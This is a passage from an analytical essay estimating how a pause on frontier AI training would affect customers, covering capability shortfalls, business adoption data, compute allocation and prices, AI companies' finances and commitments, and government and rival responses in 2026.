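A cap on post-training would change the result much more. It would reduce g, because companies could improve only the software around their models. It would also shorten the period before customers noticed anything, because companies could no longer turn newly pretrained models into usable products and could release only those that had already completed post-training. If that supply lasted one month and g fell to 0.2, the shortfall would begin in month one and reach 4.8 months.

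A ban on releasing new or updated models would affect customers from the first day. If better software still supplied a fifth of normal progress, a six-month halt would again cause a shortfall of 4.8 months. This table compares the four cases for a halt of that length.

| What the halt covers | Shortfall begins | Largest shortfall | After the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining runs only | Month 7 | 3 months | Remains unless developers catch up |
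| All pretraining, including runs in progress | Month 4 | 3 months | Remains unless developers catch up |
| All pretraining and post-training | Month 1 | 4.8 months | Remains unless developers catch up |
| Release of new or updated models | At once | 4.8 months | Disappears as companies release what they have built |

A release ban disrupts customers the most while it is in force but has the smallest long-term effect. Laboratories would keep training during the ban, so when it ended they could offer the models that customers would have had without it. After a halt to training, those models would not exist yet.

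For pauses much longer than six months, a constant g is too optimistic, because companies would gradually use up the easiest improvements to their existing models. If g were 0.5 for the first six months of a two-year halt to all pretraining and 0.2 for the remaining eighteen, the shortfall would reach 17.4 months, compared with 12 if g stayed at 0.5. The shortfall would still begin in month four. An indefinite halt and a six-month pause would therefore look the same to customers at first, and most of the difference would appear only in the second year.

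### The two years after GPT-4

The largest training runs stopped growing for a while after March 2023, so that period offers a rough test of these ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The first model that probably exceeded this by a wide margin was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5.0 × 10^25. Google announced it in December 2023 and began selling access in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release.

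Even that lead is uncertain. Epoch AI rates both estimates as low-precision, and when it infers a model's compute from benchmark scores, as it did in part for Gemini Ultra, its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. Its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is firmer but only 1.8 times the figure for GPT-4. The first model to exceed GPT-4's compute beyond reasonable doubt was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times the GPT-4 figure. The database *Compute-intensive models* dates Grok-3 to 17 February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4.

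After Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the company moved slowly towards larger models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo, introduced in November 2023, took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, too close to the estimate for GPT-4 to distinguish the two models' training compute. It estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

Customers still got many new products. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 8 flagship releases from seven laboratories between March and December 2023, and 12 more in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was a strong competitor to GPT-4, and Epoch AI considers the two models' training compute similar. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

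Sales also grew quickly. According to Todd, the revenue of frontier AI companies rose 3.2-fold in 2024, when most customers were using models of roughly GPT-4's scale, then 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Growth was therefore strong even in the slowest of the three years. The figures also fit the view that better models would have sold even faster, though sales depend on prices and on how quickly firms adopt what is available too.

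All this is consistent with the worked example, but it is weak evidence about a moratorium, mainly because nobody was forbidden to train. Google kept working on Gemini Ultra, and OpenAI could start its next large run whenever it chose. Several of the new products came from rivals catching up with GPT-4 through their own new pretraining runs. A cap at GPT-4's level might have allowed most of those runs, but a ban on all new frontier pretraining would have blocked them. The market was also so young that sales could multiply as businesses tried the technology for the first time, even if the models barely improved.

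Larger runs may also have been worth less then than they are now. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting good enough returns from scaling up pretraining, and the disappointment many people felt with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 when it appeared in February 2025. Customers might have lost little from a halt to larger runs in that period. If dprkay is right that Mythos brought a substantial jump, they would have lost considerably more from a similar halt in early 2026.

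## How fast customers take up the models they already have

A pause that set back the best available model by three months would affect only customers who would otherwise have used a better one. Many businesses use no AI at all, and many others use it lightly. For them the main delay is the adoption lag, the time between a model's release and its wide productive use, which can be far longer than the delay in release. Wade (2026) writes in *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* that most companies are far from using everything current technology can do. If he is right, AI products could keep spreading for years without any improvement in the models.

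### Four stages with separate speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and divide the process into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. In an example from Narayanan's slides on the paper, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and people making simple apps with it are the early adopters.

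A training pause affects invention, but the stages that follow usually take longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, which also required different hiring and training. Better generators probably wouldn't have shortened that delay much.

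Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If faster invention would barely speed up the economic effects, a slowdown should barely delay them either, as long as firms still have unused capabilities to adopt. However, Narayanan and Kapoor are not arguing for a pause, and they oppose drastic interventions based on fears of superintelligence. Their claim also concerns economic transformation, which requires much more than commercial deployment, since an AI company can multiply its sales many times before productivity statistics change.

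Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as assessing insurance risk or the risk of reoffending. Most of these systems use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, so a halt to frontier training would not affect them.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful survey of business adoption. Every two weeks it questions 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks in "producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began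 asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%.

Adoption has continued to grow under the new wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Census data, shows a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. Adoption is much higher among businesses with at least 250 employees, for which Willison's average of the six latest surveys was 40.7%, up from about 30% in February.

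The early October figures are the last before another break in the series, because the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with a presidential order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they use AI has since risen to 13.9%, although nobody has shown that the new wording caused the rise.

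Other measures give higher figures, largely because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. The financial technology company Ramp counts businesses that pay for AI, in a series published in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled American adults about their own use.

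| Measure | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey, all US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (September–October 2026) |
| Census survey, weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | The same | 32% (November 2025–January 2026) |
| McKinsey survey (EconoTimes) | Respondent's organisation is scaling AI | 44% (May–June 2026) |
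| Ramp spending data (St. Louis Fed) | Business pays for an AI product or service | More than half (September 2026) |
| Rainie and Anderson | US adult used a language model in the past week | 65% (May 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firm actively uses AI, according to an executive | 69% (published February 2026) |

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement between surveys of firms to how they measure adoption. The Census figure is the best guide to how many firms have not yet started using AI. It shows adoption rising by about 0.7 percentage points a month since November 2025. At that pace, it would take another three years for adoption to reach half of all firms.

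Even firms that use AI may not use it much. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents reported a positive effect on earnings, fewer than said their organisations were scaling AI. The three years before the study by Yotzov and colleagues included a long period when models were much weaker, so their results are weak evidence of what firms could do with the models of late 2026. They do suggest that much of the value of those models is still unrealised.

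### What holds firms back

Firms often have to reorganise their data before a model can use it. IMD's *The AI reskilling paradox* reports that close to 80% of companies admit major gaps in data preparation. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that each industry, and sometimes each firm, will have to learn separately how to use AI for complex work, partly because firms are reluctant to share sensitive data.

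Reliability is harder to judge in practice than in a test. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to insist on long trials.

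Ford's experience shows how much the success of AI systems can depend on staff. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ryan McManus, who advises company boards, says Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated systems that it hoped would replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and mentor younger workers. It has since returned to the top of J.D. Power's quality rankings. McManus also blames slow adoption on a shortage of people who know how to use AI and on executives protecting themselves.

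Uncertainty about responsibility also slows adoption. Wade (2025) described companies that had never told staff what they may do with AI. Some employees avoided it, while others put company documents into personal accounts, increasing the risk of leaks. Companies also buy technology on their own schedules. O'Connell (2026), in *Enterprises Don't Refresh Tech Every Six Weeks*, argues that investors have valued AI companies as if their customers could keep up with the pace of releases.

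A training pause would remove none of these obstacles, and firms could keep working on them during the pause. But better models can reduce some of them. A more reliable model needs less checking, and a model that writes good software can help write the code that connects it to a firm's systems. The adoption lag therefore depends partly on the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of the stages tends to obscure.

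### Products that need a better model

The main objection is that some products cannot exist until models are good enough. In June 2026, Amodei recalled that four years earlier models could hardly write a sensible line of code. A freeze at that point would still have let firms adopt code completion, which suggests the next few lines to a programmer, but wider adoption would not have turned it into an agent that could finish a job alone.

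A small gain in reliability can suddenly make such a product possible. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, that is 0.6% when p is 0.95, 37% when p is 0.99 and 90% when p is 0.999. A customer who would never pay for the first agent might use the third every day. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes.

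Coding is also a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but "appears to be modest". By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. These companies can adopt AI exceptionally easily, because their staff understand the models and need nobody's permission to buy them. Their experience still shows that adoption can take only months when the obstacles are low and the product is good enough.

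*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison with electricity. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan maintained his position in July 2026, writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. He adds that even then no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This seems right about the whole economy, but a pause could still block a valuable product long before any economy-wide effect appeared.

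### Use before and after new models

If new models drive adoption, use should rise faster after major releases. The clearest jump in Ramp's data followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT was mainly a new product, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year and then post-trained it for conversation. A ban on new pretraining runs imposed in the summer of 2022 would have allowed the launch.

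Adoption has also stalled while models were improving. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Ramp's figure had flattened after rising for ten months. A few months later, a chart of the Census data appeared to show large firms cutting back. Both reports of a slowdown were premature. Ramp's figure had passed 50% by September 2026, and the Census Bureau's has kept rising under its new wording.

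The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 offers a more recent comparison. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at between 17% and 20% from December to early May, which implies that it rose by at most about half a point a month from November to May. From May to early October it rose by about 0.9 points a month. The timing only loosely fits the view that a better model speeds up adoption. Adoption already averaged just over 21% in the second quarter, so the acceleration probably began before many firms could have started using Fable 5.

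Firms' plans give some evidence on the other side. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares the AI use firms expected with their actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. Firms were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter but it grew by 14%. The recent figures suggest that firms mostly carried out plans they had made before the newest models appeared, though some may have made those plans expecting better models.

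AI revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI. The share of US firms using AI grew by about two fifths between November 2025 and early October 2026. Over much the same period, frontier AI companies' revenue grew at an annualised rate of eightfold, on Todd's figures. The comparison is rough, because the revenue is worldwide and includes consumers, and the Census survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size. But the gap is so large that most of the revenue growth must have come from customers spending more rather than from new firms starting to use AI. New capabilities probably matter most for spending per customer, because an agent that can work for hours uses far more computation than a chatbot answering questions.

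### Whether buyers would wait

Rapid progress gives firms a reason to delay, since a system they install today may soon be out of date. A firm is better off waiting for the next large improvement if replacing the current system would cost more than the firm would gain from using it until then. Tunguz found that large improvements come about 3.5 months apart, so a firm should wait only if replacement would cost more than 3.5 months of benefits. If a pause halved the rate of progress, the improvements would be seven months apart and fewer firms would have reason to wait.

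For a chatbot subscription, r is close to zero and there is little reason to wait in either case. For a hospital that must repeat months of validation, r may be large, and a stable model would be an advantage. Suppliers could benefit too. Filip van Elsen, a lawyer at Allen & Overy, said in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* that a pause would give suppliers time to consolidate how they deploy software and test it more rigorously.

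If the pause were a ban on releases, customers would know towards its end that much better models were about to arrive, so m would be small and many might hold back. A pause could also reduce the competitive pressure that makes firms adopt AI. In January 2026, experts at the business school IMD were telling leaders that it was too risky to wait and see (IMD, *Companies must do more with AI, now*, 2026). Nobody has measured how these effects balance. Adoption grew strongly in 2026 while models were changing very quickly, so waiting for better models cannot have been the main obstacle. Any boost from stability would probably be modest outside heavily regulated work.

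### Which deployments a pause would delay

A six-month halt to pretraining would hardly affect a small firm buying its first chatbot, a bank connecting an existing model to its records, or a hospital testing such a model. These projects depend on the customer's own work, and most could continue through a halt of several years. Only a halt that also restricted inference could interrupt a service already in use.

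The halt would delay products that need a more capable model, such as agents for longer tasks or for work where mistakes are expensive. With the central figures from the earlier worked example, a product that would have become possible in month three arrives on time, one due in month six arrives two months late, and anything due from month seven onwards arrives three months late. Under an indefinite freeze, some categories of product would never appear, however widely customers adopted the existing ones.

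A three-month delay is short compared with the decades AI may take to spread, but it can substantially reduce a young product's sales. If sales would have grown eightfold a year, launching three months late would leave them about 40% lower on any given date during that growth. Software companies and other heavy users would feel the loss first, because they adopt new capabilities quickly and have fewer existing ones left to adopt.

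## Where the computing power and the money would go

A chip that stops training a new model can serve customers instead, so a pause might make existing AI products cheaper and easier to get while delaying their successors. A pause could also alarm the investors who pay for the chips. Customers would notice any improvement in price or access within weeks, but any drop in investment might take years to affect them, because companies arrange computing power long before they use it.

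### How companies divide their chips

OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Using The Information's reporting, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

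Anthropic's split has probably moved towards inference since then. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, based on figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its compute spending over the first nine months was only 4.3 times as high, based on figures from the investor research firm Sacra. This evidence is indirect, because a company can also earn more from each chip by running its models more efficiently.

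Only a small part of R&D compute goes to the final training runs that produce finished models, and most of the rest goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. A pause would therefore free much more computing power if it stopped experiments as well as final runs.

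The table gives a rough calculation for both cases. It uses the 2025 splits, applies OpenAI's 9.6% to both companies and treats spending as a stand-in for chips.

| Chips moved to inference | Extra inference at OpenAI | Extra inference at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Those used for final training runs | About 10% | About 15% |
| All R&D chips | About 100% | About 150% |

The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have freed at most the smaller amount. Laboratories could have continued their experiments and post-training, and their own researchers would have wanted the spare chips. The laboratories might also have kept some chips in reserve for training after the pause. A cap as low as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would free much more, because many experiments would exceed it too. But customers would benefit only if inspectors let the chips run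 at full speed.

A 10% increase in inference capacity would be small compared with the market's recent growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a 10% increase would equal three to five weeks of growth, and a doubling would equal five to nine months.

Stopping a training run may also add less capacity when customers most want it than the annual totals suggest, because Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), already schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Moving work between chips should be fairly easy, at least for Anthropic, which has built software to distribute its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

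Serving some customers does not take chips away from training. In 2025, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute served people who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A developer may be unable to move such capacity to research, so a training pause would free little of it.

### Shortages and prices

Extra computing capacity is valuable now because it is scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic has been paying heavily for more capacity. According to Sacra, its compute bill reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter, and the company blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. If Anthropic could use chips from training to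 serve customers, it would need to rent fewer at those prices.

Customers might first notice looser usage limits and faster answers. Prices would fall once providers had more capacity than they could sell at the current price. Suppose demand follows Q = kP^(−1.5), where Q is the amount of inference customers buy, P is its price and k is a constant. Providers would then have to cut prices by about 6% to sell 10% more inference, and by 37% to sell twice as much. The exponent is only illustrative. Better methods already lower the cost of a given capability faster than a 6% price cut would.

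The way laboratories pay for computing power would strengthen their incentive to sell it during a pause. Kahn explains that Anthropic owes much of its computing bill however little it uses the chips. A company in that position saves almost nothing by leaving a chip idle, so it should accept any price that covers the small additional cost of running the chip. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and these customers could quickly use more if prices fell.

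Heavy users would get most of the benefit, since cheaper inference would do little for firms still getting ready to use AI. For customers who run agents for hours at a time, a pause that freed most R&D chips could speed up deployment for several months, even as it delayed the next model.

### What the companies have promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments have grown so quickly that published totals soon go out of date. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites The Information's estimate that the company entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In October, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus required before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States. Forlini found commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion in it, and Kahn found as much as $750 billion after including chip leases. *Anthropic’s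 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing.

The payments stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion, including that amount, before the end of 2030. The remainder averages about $117 billion a year.

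If a pause stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing, the company would take in about $67 billion a year, based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. That is slightly less than its commitments for the first year, even before it pays its staff. It could easily cover that gap, since it had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From the second year the gap would be at least $50 billion a year, and the October reserve would run out in less than three years. Money from its November stock market listing would extend that period.

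The assumption of no growth is pessimistic, because sales rose quickly in 2024 even though the largest training runs had stopped growing. Amodei has also said that Anthropic bases its plans on a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. A six-month pause alone would therefore be unlikely to endanger the company, but a halt of several years could, particularly if customers lost interest in models that no longer improved.

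OpenAI depends more on outside money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026. But OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, so that revenue would not have covered even its computing costs.

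### How a pause could shrink future capacity

Investors value AI companies mainly for profits they expect years from now. If a pause delayed all of those profits by d years and investors discounted them at a rate r, their present value would fall to (1 + r)^(−d) times its earlier level. At a discount rate of 15%, the three-month shortfall in the earlier worked example would reduce it by about 3.4%, and the 17.4-month shortfall from a two-year halt would reduce it by 18%.

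Shareholders would lose proportionately more, because fixed payments would still be due while profits were delayed. If a company's future income is worth $100 billion and its fixed payments are worth $60 billion, shareholders are left with $40 billion, and a 3.4% fall in the value of the income would cut their stake by 8.5%. Investors might also fear that the government would extend the pause, and that fear could easily cost more than the original delay.

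Lower valuations would make it harder for companies to sell shares or borrow. Some potential lenders are also suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic has potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, and they sell it computing power and buy its models. Trouble at one company could therefore affect the others in several ways at once.

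Customers could still use existing data centres. Even if an operator went bankrupt, a new owner would have good reason to run the chips, because most of the cost of a data centre comes before it opens. Tighter credit would mostly affect projects that had not begun, so a shock in early 2027 might leave customers short of capacity in 2028 or 2029. Chips freed from training would help meet demand in the meantime, but only until demand exceeded the capacity they added.

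The balance therefore depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. A fixed six-month halt would probably give customers slightly more capacity during the pause and do little lasting damage to investment. An indefinite halt would free more chips if it covered experiments, but would remove one of the main reasons to build more. Demand for existing models could still justify many new data centres, though fewer than investors are paying for now.

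OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A pause would not directly affect most of the rest, but its owners might find it harder to borrow if lenders became nervous about AI in general.

### What filings and markets reveal

Anthropic told prospective investors that its business needs fast progress. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, reports that the company's core plan is to use AI to help build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down further only if the rest of the industry did the same. It also wrote that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments, though it expects its growth rate to fall over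 time.

An AI company that slowed down alone could lose customers to its rivals, while a pause that covered every competitor would leave customers with nowhere better to go. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing and attributed partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. The company's valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. Slowing alone could lead to more quarters like that one.

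Share prices give only indirect evidence of how investors reacted to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which Altman and Musk supported, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time. AI shares fell sharply later in the autumn, but Reuters' coverage of the fall on 5 November cited worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Those worries could have lowered prices regardless of Amodei's call.

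Anthropic's own listing is more informative. In mid-November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth up to $64.35 billion, alongside a separate $26 billion placement, according to EconoTimes. The shares began trading on 19 November, two months after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace. That call evidently did not prevent the company from going public. But investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, so the listing is little guide to how they would respond to a mandatory pause.

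Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) offers some support, linking the short length of Anthropic's 14-day wait to investor pressure to release models. But "will not let" is too strong, because Anthropic has also delayed its next pretraining run and has enough cash to survive a longer delay.

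### Whether the companies want a slowdown for their own benefit

Critics suspect that calls for a slowdown serve the companies that make them. One suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

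Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, whose main requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to hold back its large or foreign competitors. Refusing Chinese customers does nothing to dispel that suspicion.

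After the September calls, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, argued that a slowdown could give laboratories time to recover their spending and put off stricter laws, such as Senator Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. It said that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could also keep smaller and Chinese companies from catching up. It added that a safety pause would be a convenient public explanation if progress had reached a plateau, but this fits poorly with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

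Cutting costs is not a very convincing motive for Anthropic to want a pause. It would still owe much of the money for its computing power, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Raising revenue is a more convincing motive. If every laboratory stopped large training runs together, each could sell more inference from chips it was already paying for, without fear that a rival would release a better model. OpenAI, which had large losses in 2025, might have gained more from this than Anthropic.

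Whether a pause would protect leading AI companies from rivals depends on its design. A cap on only the most capable models would stop the leaders while followers caught up, so a leader would be unlikely to choose it for profit. Costly licences would favour large companies, and the export limits in Amodei's September plan would favour American ones. Blackman (2026), in *AI slow-down?*, asks whether calls for a slowdown are about safety or slowing competition, and notes that SpaceX was "doubling down" at the same time. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its xAI business but has also agreed to supply it with up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029.

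The prospectus is inconclusive. A company that secretly expected to profit from slowing down would have little reason to warn investors that it must keep improving its models to survive. But the warning is mainly about losing to rivals, so the company could still want a slowdown that binds everyone. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

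Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, concludes that a coordinated slowdown could ease financial pressure, but that public evidence does not establish this pressure as the motive. That seems right, and some of the evidence points to safety concerns instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment and stayed at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Some people inside the industry clearly hold these fears sincerely, though that does not establish why their employers adopted a given policy.

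A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a real sacrifice, since its customers can leave and its rivals have made no matching commitment. But Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it no longer had to persuade investors to buy into the listing. The delay is also only six weeks long, so good publicity might make up for much of what the company loses.

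## Whether rivals would carry on regardless

The most common objection to any pause is that if one company or country stops, others will continue. Anthropic's competitors, for example, can keep training while it delays its next pretraining run. On this view, a pause changes who sells the best AI but has little effect on when it arrives. The side that stops loses sales and some of its influence over how others build the technology. An American moratorium would slow American companies while customers bought much the same products from less careful developers abroad.

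Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. Pichai and Gates argued more broadly that a pause achieves little unless everyone joins. After the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and mentions his example of Alibaba's chief executive, who had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Pethokoukis repeated the argument in May 2026 in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*. Amodei accepts part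 of it, since one of his reasons for opposing a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The objection is that rivals would continue, that they would catch up before the pause ended, and that customers would then switch to their products. All three are plausible if a single company stops, because other American laboratories are close behind and many customers can leave at short notice. If the whole United States stopped, the main rivals would be Chinese, and they are further behind.

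If rivals only carry out their existing plans, a pause still reduces the total amount of frontier training worldwide. The reduction is smaller if restricted activity moves to companies or countries outside the restriction, which is called leakage. For example, American companies might train models in foreign data centres, or their researchers might take jobs abroad. If a moratorium stopped 100 large training runs in the United States and caused 20 extra runs elsewhere, the leakage rate would be 20%. But the date when a new capability first appears depends on the fastest developer still working, so one strong rival can matter more than the total amount of training.

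### What governments have said

Beijing rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China has no plans to slow down.

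However, Amodei had not offered China an equal halt. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China while the two countries tried to coordinate. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. Any government would have reason to refuse a deal that required it to slow down and stay behind, so the reply is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a halt that bound both sides equally. Some Chinese officials do take the risks seriously. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

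President Trump also refuses to slow down. He said in September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in an emergency but would not limit anyone's AI training.

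Britain wants an international agreement, though not a pause. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter.

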